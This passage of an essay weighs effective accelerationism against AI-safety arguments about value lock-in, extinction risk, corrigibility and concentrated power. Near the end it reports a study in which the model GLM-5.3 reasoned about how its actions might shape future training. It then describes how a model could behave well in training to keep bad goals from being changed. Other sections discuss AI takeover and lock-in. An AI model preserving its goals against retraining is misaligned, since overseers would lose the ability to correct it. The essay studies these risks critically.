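Verdon responded mildly on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He described d/acc as a fork of e/acc that seeks a middle ground with effective altruism and AI safety, and said that "the real optimum is always somewhere in the middle". E/acc pushes for speed and disruption because he thought everyone else was pushing the other way, and he said he would probably support AI safety if nobody were working on it. His reasoning supports e/acc as a way to offset opposing views, but it doesn't establish where the right balance lies.

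He faced harder questions in MLStreetTalk's *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer* (2024), a three-hour debate with Connor Leahy, who then ran the AI safety company Conjecture. They began with whether any technology should be banned, then discussed leaded petrol and a method for causing false vacuum collapse, a hypothetical event in which a bubble of altered physics would spread at almost the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

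These examples support Leahy's argument that a society has to set bounds on competition. Leaded petrol harmed people who never bought it, so customers had little reason to reject it. After a vacuum collapse, nobody would be left to learn from the mistake. Verdon's case was stronger when he warned about over-legislation and centralised control. An authority strong enough to stop every dangerous project could also stop every useful one, so anyone who proposes one needs to explain how to keep it from misusing its power.

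They also argued about whether facts about growth can show what people ought to value. Verdon briefly admitted that free energy and growth were not his only ultimate values. This concession was important because it meant he had to decide what to do when growth threatened his other values.

### Keeping variance but avoiding disaster

Verdon restated his argument in July 2026 in Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, an interview with the physicist Steve Hsu for a documentary about AI. Despite his admission to Leahy, he again derived what is good from a single physical measure of progress. He said that "doomers" want to "kill variance" so that the world will behave as they expect. Computer scientists distinguish between exploiting the best option found so far and exploring for a better one, and in Verdon's view a society without variance only exploits.

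Hsu mostly agreed with Verdon, but suggested that the safety side would accept "as much variance as we can get" provided the risk of things going very badly for humans stayed as low as possible. Verdon answered that this is impossible because disruptive innovations, like disasters, are rare and unpredictable. He argued that removing the extremes would "crystallize the current system" and make it so rigid that it would break when the world changed.

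It is statistically possible to remove one extreme and keep the other. Suppose the results of many projects follow a bell curve, and someone prevents the worst 2.3 per cent, those more than two standard deviations below the average. The remaining results have 89 per cent of the original variance and include every spectacular success.

Verdon's reply is stronger as a claim about what people can know. Nobody can sort projects by their results before trying them, and the most promising technologies may also be the most dangerous, so a nervous regulator could easily prevent the best outcomes along with the worst. But Verdon thinks people can sometimes see danger coming. Earlier in the Manifold interview, he warned that people obsessed with bioweapons end up exploring designs close to the worst outcomes, and then a virus may leak from a laboratory. He wanted AI companies to focus on something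 more positive. This is very close to the answer Hsu gave for the safety side.

Verdon also compared Berkeley, where he thinks people want to reduce variance, with San Francisco, where start-ups take risks and a few make a fortune. If a start-up fails, its investors lose their money, but other companies can carry on. The comparison does not apply to a project whose failure would destroy everyone else too.

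He made another concession when he discussed the future of the human species. If people stay the same, he said, they will become less fit and eventually die out, but if they drift very quickly, they will lose mutual information with their "original anchor". Mutual information measures how much you can learn about one thing from another. Suppose each generation copies a yes-or-no value from the previous one and gets it wrong 1 per cent of the time. After 50 generations, someone who knew the original answer could guess the current one correctly 68 per cent of the time. After 200 generations, they would be right 51 per cent of the time, barely better than a coin toss. Humans need thousands of years for 200 generations, but Hendrycks thinks AI systems could go through several generations within minutes.

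In 2023, Verdon told the Lex Fridman Podcast that people should maximise their mutual information with the future by accelerating. If very fast drift destroys this information, the best speed is not always the highest, and it can differ from one thing to another. A civilisation could replace its machines every year but keep its ban on slavery for good, and people who want to align AI are largely asking which things should be kept in the same way as that ban. Verdon did not make this argument. He listed several possible futures, including genetically altered humans, people who merge with machines, and machines with no link to humans at all. He said he was "at peace" with all of them because nobody can stop them, though he also fears that the safety movement will stop them.

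### Concentrated power and fixed values

Many of Verdon's complaints about AI companies are about power, and would make sense even if no AI had fixed values. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he compared control of AI to quantum computing, where engineers spread information over many parts so that damage to one part does not destroy it. He argued that there is no such protection if a few people control most AI. His example was OpenAI, where he said a couple of board members had recently come close to bringing down the organisation.

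By 2026, Verdon's main target was Anthropic, which he accused of being obsessed with building a singleton AI. He told Manifold that he considers its chief executive, Dario Amodei, a good person, but that so much power in one place will attract people who are not. He thought recent events had proved him right. By his account, Anthropic clashed with the US administration and lost control of its own model, which others used for warfare against the company's wishes while its other customers lost access. Verdon argued that this would not have happened if OpenAI and xAI had models as powerful as Anthropic's. If his account is accurate, a company can lose control of what it builds, but the episode did not make anyone's values permanent.

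He also claimed, without giving details, that Anthropic had made its Fable model quietly sabotage knowledge about machine learning. This charge is closer to his argument about culture, because users cannot correct a bias they do not know about.

Concentrated power and fixed values are separate dangers. If a dictator owned every advanced AI, and the AIs obeyed even when the dictator had a change of heart, the result would be tyranny, but no values would be fixed. Power would be widely spread if a billion people each owned an AI, but the culture might still stop evolving if every AI followed the same unchangeable moral code. Verdon's remedies mostly address concentrated power. He wants open-source models, rival laboratories and a constitutional right to AI computing power, modelled on the American right to bear arms. These would keep the culture evolving only if the rival models had different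 values. Protecting against one danger can even increase the other, because an AI that refused to help anybody seize power, whatever its owner ordered, would be a useful defence against a dictator but would need at least one value that its owner could not change.

Hsu argued in the Manifold interview that any attempt to control AI progress will concentrate power. He reasoned that if even one country as small as Singapore keeps building AI, it will overtake everyone else, so the restrictions need a world government, and whoever runs that government can control the rest of humanity. This is a good argument against a worldwide ban, but it does not apply to the liability and audits that Verdon supports. Fridman had put it better in 2023, saying that both slowing down and speeding up can either centralise or decentralise power. Buterin polled people on three platforms about a technology too dangerous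 to release to everyone. They overwhelmingly preferred delaying it by ten years to giving anyone a monopoly, whichever of three monopolists he suggested. His respondents are not a representative sample, but they did not think that delay and monopoly had to go together.

Fridman also asked whether an AI could itself become the central power. Verdon replied that it would be inefficient for one mind to control everything. A chief executive with 10,000 direct reports could not absorb all the information, so companies have layers of managers who each deal with a small part of it. This is a good reason to expect advanced AI to consist of many parts, but those parts could still have a single owner, since one person can own a company with ten layers of managers.

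If AI does have many owners, Hendrycks's argument becomes more pressing, because competitors have more reason to drop constraints that slow them down. Verdon has become slightly more open to limits on competition. He told Manifold that he used to favour pure decentralisation but now thinks some balance is necessary. He thinks the top of a hierarchy should make only a few simple decisions, as the US central bank does, because very little information reaches it. He accepted that some AI regulation might be appropriate, but he had not seen a proposal with the right scope and preferred to have none until people understand the technology better. A few broad limits that leave everything else open would still allow a lot of variance, and they are roughly what Hsu said the safety side would ask for.

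## The reply, 2020 to 2026: preventing catastrophe without fixing values

People who work on AI safety can accept much of the e/acc argument, including that a civilisation should keep trying different ways of living, and still reject its conclusion. They can reply that a civilisation can do this only while it exists and can still change course. Preventing catastrophe need not fix a society's values, just as a ban on arson constrains a city without dictating what people build.

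Preventing catastrophe leaves many more futures possible than fixing values does. Suppose humanity has a thousand possible long-run futures and goes extinct in fifty of them. Ruling those out leaves 950, which can differ in every other way. A regime that permanently imposed one moral code might leave two or three.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argued in *AGI and Lock-In* that AGI would make extreme kinds of lock-in technologically feasible. The full text, Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), defines a feature of the future as locked in at some moment if a very well-informed observer would be notably uncertain about its long-run outcome before then and much less uncertain afterwards. Extinction counts as lock-in under this definition because it settles every question about human culture, so anyone who fears lock-in also has a reason to fear extinction.

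Permanent takeover by AI is a harder case. The philosopher William MacAskill points out in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, that AIs that took over would probably build a growing civilisation of their own. People who call this a catastrophe have to judge that the AI civilisation would be worse than a human one. If a single AI with fixed goals took over, variety would end as surely as under a human dictator, so Verdon would have his own reasons to object. If many AIs took over and kept competing, variety might survive. Verdon says he is at peace with machine successors, so the safety side would have to persuade him that competition among them could destroy what people value.

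### How much safety is worth to someone who prizes experiment

If each of the next 100 equal periods carries a 1 per cent risk of an irreversible loss, the chance of getting through all of them without one is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. If the risk is 0.1 per cent per period, the chance rises to about 90 per cent.

This gives people who value experiment a reason to cut the risk, and the same figures show how many experiments they should be willing to give up to do so. A civilisation can expect to complete about 63 of the 100 periods at the higher risk and about 95 at the lower. If every completed period would otherwise produce the same number of experiments, the precautions are worthwhile as long as they prevent fewer than about a third of those experiments. But if the original risk is only 0.01 per cent and the precautions again cut it tenfold, they are worthwhile only if they prevent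 less than half of one per cent.

So the reply depends heavily on how large the danger is. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at about one in six, including about one in ten from unaligned AI. He put the risk from natural causes, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, at about one in 10,000. These are one careful person's judgements, and there are no past AI catastrophes to check the AI estimate against. Someone who thinks AI is about as dangerous as asteroids could reasonably accept very few restrictions on it.

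The calculation is also based on a constant level of risk. If most of the danger falls in the few decades when people first build very capable AI, strict precautions could be temporary, and people would give up much less by taking them.

Finally, it assumes that the precautions create no irreversible danger themselves. An authority that cut the risk of extinction from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent per period, but had a 0.9 per cent chance per period of becoming a permanent tyranny, would leave the total risk unchanged. This is the best e/acc answer to the arithmetic, and Finnveden and colleagues make a similar point about lock-in. A society with a fixed chance each year of entering a state it cannot leave will very probably enter one eventually.

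### Three things alignment could aim at

Whether alignment adds to the danger of lock-in depends on what engineers try to align an AI with.

They could write in *present values*, which comes closest to what the e/acc objection describes. If engineers in 1800 had given a very powerful machine the dominant opinions of their day and made it resist changes, it might still be enforcing slavery. Such a machine would resemble Verdon's immortal king, but it would stop a whole culture from changing only if its values were detailed. A machine that enforced only a ban on weapons able to destroy civilisation would leave most of culture alone.

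AI companies describe their written rules for models as provisional. According to Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, OpenAI intends its specification to apply up to three months ahead, and Anthropic expects its constitution for Claude to change in important ways. The rules may last longer anyway, according to the essay, because developers train new models partly on the output of old ones, which can pass on attitudes as well as skills. Companies also find it hard to reopen an internal agreement, and customers build software that relies on a model refusing certain requests. If AIs began improving one another within weeks, the people in charge might keep the old rules because they had no time to write better ones.

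Another aim is *values as people would revise them*. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a version of this in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). His AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together, and it would act where those wishes agree. An AI built this way in 1800 might have abolished slavery, because it would have considered what slaveholders would think after learning and reflecting more.

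This fixes a procedure and leaves the conclusions open, but someone still has to make major choices about whose wishes count and what sort of growth counts as an improvement. Verdon's complaint about planners also applies. People often learn what they value by living in a new way, so an AI would have to predict the results of experiments that nobody has run. If it predicted them badly and acted irreversibly, it could prevent the discoveries that would have corrected its mistake.

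*Corrigibility*, an AI's acceptance of being corrected, retrained or shut down by the people responsible for it, does the least to fix values in place, because those people can change the AI as they change their minds. But it keeps values open to change only as far as those people want, and a corrigible AI would also obey a dictator. The *Stickiness* essay therefore doubts that absolute corrigibility would be good in every situation, and recommends that companies prepare ways to reduce it later. But reducing it too early could make mistaken values permanent.

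### The fear of lock-in among safety writers

Two years before Verdon and bayeslord warned against a static equilibrium, Ord counted a permanently bad social order as an existential catastrophe, alongside extinction. He proposed that humanity first make itself safe, then spend a long time working out what it values, and only then take bold and irreversible steps. He called the middle stage the long reflection.

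MacAskill made lock-in a central theme of *What We Owe the Future* (2022). The economist Robin Hanson quotes the book at length in a critical review, *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*. In the quoted passages, MacAskill recommends more cultural and political diversity, free speech and political experiments, much as Verdon does. Unlike Verdon, he thinks this variety needs protection, because a culture that wins a military or economic contest may suppress the others. He describes a "lock-in paradox", in which people have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values.

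The most detailed account of how lock-in could happen is still the one by Finnveden and colleagues. They argue that it is feasible and mostly leave aside whether it is likely. Their argument has four steps:

1. *AGI could store values precisely.* Nobody can ask the writers of the Bible about a new technology. An institution with AGI could preserve a whole mind, either an emulated human brain or an AI that had studied the founders' wishes, and ask it about new cases. Copying protects against errors. If each copy has a 1 per cent chance of corruption and a computer follows the majority, the chance of a wrong result is about 0.03 per cent with three copies and 0.001 per cent with five.
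2. *Engineers could align AIs with those values.* The institution would need only human-level AIs that roughly shared its goals. If it already dominated the world, it could also use slow and expensive methods, because no rival could overtake it.
3. *The institution could prevent value drift.* AIs have to learn in order to be useful, and learning might change their values. The institution could reset them often, bring back an unaltered original to judge important questions, and have less-informed copies check better-informed ones. If some line of thought kept producing doubts, it could forbid it.
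4. *The institution could prevent disruption.* Its loyal AIs could outnumber everyone else, watch for rebels and rebuild after natural disasters. Only alien civilisations or the eventual exhaustion of resources would be likely to stop it.

Finnveden and colleagues consider the first and last steps solid, and are less certain about the other two. They are most confident about an order that lasts for millions of years on Earth, since it could give up growth and new technology altogether. Hanson doubts the third step. In his review, he observes that cities, firms and software can outlive their makers, but that their values or behaviour often change and software decays.

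The second step partly supports the e/acc worry. Solving alignment would give a would-be tyrant workers and soldiers who never change sides, which no earlier tyrant had. But Finnveden and colleagues do not think that leaving alignment unsolved would keep the future open. If people kept building more capable AIs that they could not align, those AIs would probably end up in power.

Their account also contradicts the tenets' prediction that a static system eventually loses. Past rigid regimes had foreign rivals, ageing leaders and soldiers who could mutiny. Japan almost completely suppressed firearms until an American fleet arrived in 1853 and gave its government a reason to rearm. A worldwide institution run by aligned AIs would have no foreign rivals. If Finnveden and colleagues are right, a frozen order is more dangerous than Verdon and bayeslord suppose, because people could not count on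 it to collapse.

Decentralisation might not prevent values from becoming fixed. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill describes a future in which star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, so whoever settled them first could keep them indefinitely, without any central ruler. Individuals might also alter their own minds to make their religious or political beliefs unshakeable, perhaps under pressure from their neighbours.

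MacAskill adds that a regime would not need a perfect method at the start. If leaders could secure power for ten years, they might use that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Ten such stages would last 10,230 years. Even if each stage had a 95 per cent chance of success, the regime would have only a 60 per cent chance of completing all ten, so it would have to become more secure over time.

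He expects the spread in how good the long-run future could be to shrink by about a third this century, mostly because of things other than extinction or AI takeover. This differs from a loss of variance in Verdon's sense, because a world could keep thousands of cultures even after its overall prospects had become fairly certain.

### Whether the long reflection needs a ruler

Hanson's main objection is that a long reflection would need some power strong enough to hold back irreversible change and limit competition, and that power might then make its own values permanent. For example, somebody would have to enforce the international norms or laws MacAskill suggested for stopping any one country from becoming too populous, as antitrust law stops a company from dominating a market. Hanson expects competition to make values converge eventually, but thinks central regulation would make them converge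 much faster.

He has also argued that irreversible change is ordinary. Millions of small decisions about where to live, what to build and how to raise children add up within decades to changes that nobody could practically reverse. Stopping such changes for centuries would require far more government intrusion than preventing a nuclear war. People might also get used to a static world and decide never to let it change.

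This is a strong argument against a reflection that halts change in general. The best answer is that a reflection needs to delay only a few enormous decisions. *For A Deep Reflection*, an essay on Substack, defends the modest idea that people should wait before making choices of cosmic significance, partly because better AI could help them choose well. Families could go on changing how they live while governments postponed settling other stars. Ord suggested keeping binding international constraints to the minimum needed to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone.

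MacAskill has moved in this direction. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), he recommends that major new laws and institutions expire unless renewed. He cites Thomas Jefferson, who thought every constitution should lapse after 19 years. His modern example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. Its members began with an interim agreement, started negotiating a permanent one five years later and brought it into force four years after that. Making the first agreement temporary helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

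Expiry dates would prevent the endless reflection Hanson fears, but only if the authority cannot renew itself. MacAskill recognises a related problem in his proposals for slowing AI development. Some rely on one country or project being far ahead, and he warns that the leader could become extremely powerful. He therefore prefers a lead shared by several democracies, or held by one country in which several companies and strong legal protections divide the power. It is unknown whether such arrangements would hold under pressure.

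In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill treats the long reflection as one version of a broader goal. "Viatopia" is his word for a society that does not know its final destination but is well placed to find a good one. It would have very low catastrophic risk, keep many futures possible and let people argue about their values. It would also be stable enough that nobody could easily overturn these conditions, so some of the paradox remains.

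The order of the stages is also open to question. *Long reflection*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that reducing existential risk often conflicts with keeping moral options open, so it may make little sense to finish one task before starting the other. For instance, a worldwide surveillance system might prevent a pandemic this year but also block a moral reform in the next century, and planners would have to weigh both effects when deciding whether to build it.

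### Early evidence from language models

All of the above concerns AIs more powerful than any that now exist, but researchers have begun to look for lock-in on a smaller scale in current models. In ProgressGym (2024), Tianyi Qiu and others trained language models on texts from different centuries so that researchers could test whether alignment methods can follow changing values instead of copying the values of one period.

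Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, then studied a loop in which models learn opinions from people and repeat them to people, who become more confident and pass the opinions back. In their mathematical model, a group tries to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person makes their own noisy measurements, and an AI combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result. People treat the report as independent evidence, although it already contains their own opinions, so they count the same evidence repeatedly. The group settles on a confident false belief if:

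(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

Here N − 1 is the number of people, λ₁ is the weight the AI gives each person's belief, and λ₂ is the weight each person gives the AI's. With 100 people, it is enough for both weights to be just above 0.1.

The formula offers some support for Verdon's preference for many competing AIs. If both weights are 0.12, 100 people who share one AI are over the threshold, at 1.44. If they are split equally between two AIs that learn only from their own users, each group is below it, at 0.72. But Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give a small group's opinion more weight than a large one's. If both weights rose to 0.15, each group would be over the threshold. AIs that trained on one another's output would also reconnect the groups.

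The researchers next had 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, play people with different opinions on each of four political or social topics. Another copy played an authority that summarised their views. After repeated consultations, the simulated people converged near one end of the range of opinion on every topic. The simulated people share one model and receive no new facts from outside, so real people might behave quite differently.

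Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, which contains 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through another website over about a year. They measured the diversity of concepts related to morality, politics or religion in what people typed. This diversity fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5-turbo. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three model updates they could test. When they followed the most active 1 per cent of users individually and controlled for other influences, all six measures pointed to a loss of diversity after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

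Qiu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and say they don't know why the drops happened. A person can also ask a chatbot about fewer subjects without changing any of their beliefs. The results fall far short of showing lock-in across a society, which would require people's values to converge and then stay the same when they met new arguments. But they suggest how a culture could lose variety without a central planner. Current alignment methods treat human feedback as though the AI had not influenced it, and the researchers see a need for methods that account for this influence.

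A model might also help to preserve its own values. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, written for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Højmark and Newman (2026) reported an early sign of this. In routine tests that did not mention training, the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned that developers might train on its actions and so make similar actions more likely in future models. It sometimes took this into account when deciding what to do. Højmark and Newman had not tried to produce this reasoning, and their best guess is that it grew out of the model's attempts to earn rewards during training.

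In Højmark and Newman's examples, GLM-5.3 appeared to be protecting goals that its reasoning attributed to its developers. A model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well in training, so that training did not change those goals, and pursue them later. This would fix the model's values against the wishes of the people responsible for it, an alignment failure that corrigibility research aims to prevent. Højmark and Newman do not show that GLM-5.3 preserved any goal. For a whole society to inherit fixed values this way, the goals would have to survive repeated retraining, and people would have to give the models power that they could not take back.
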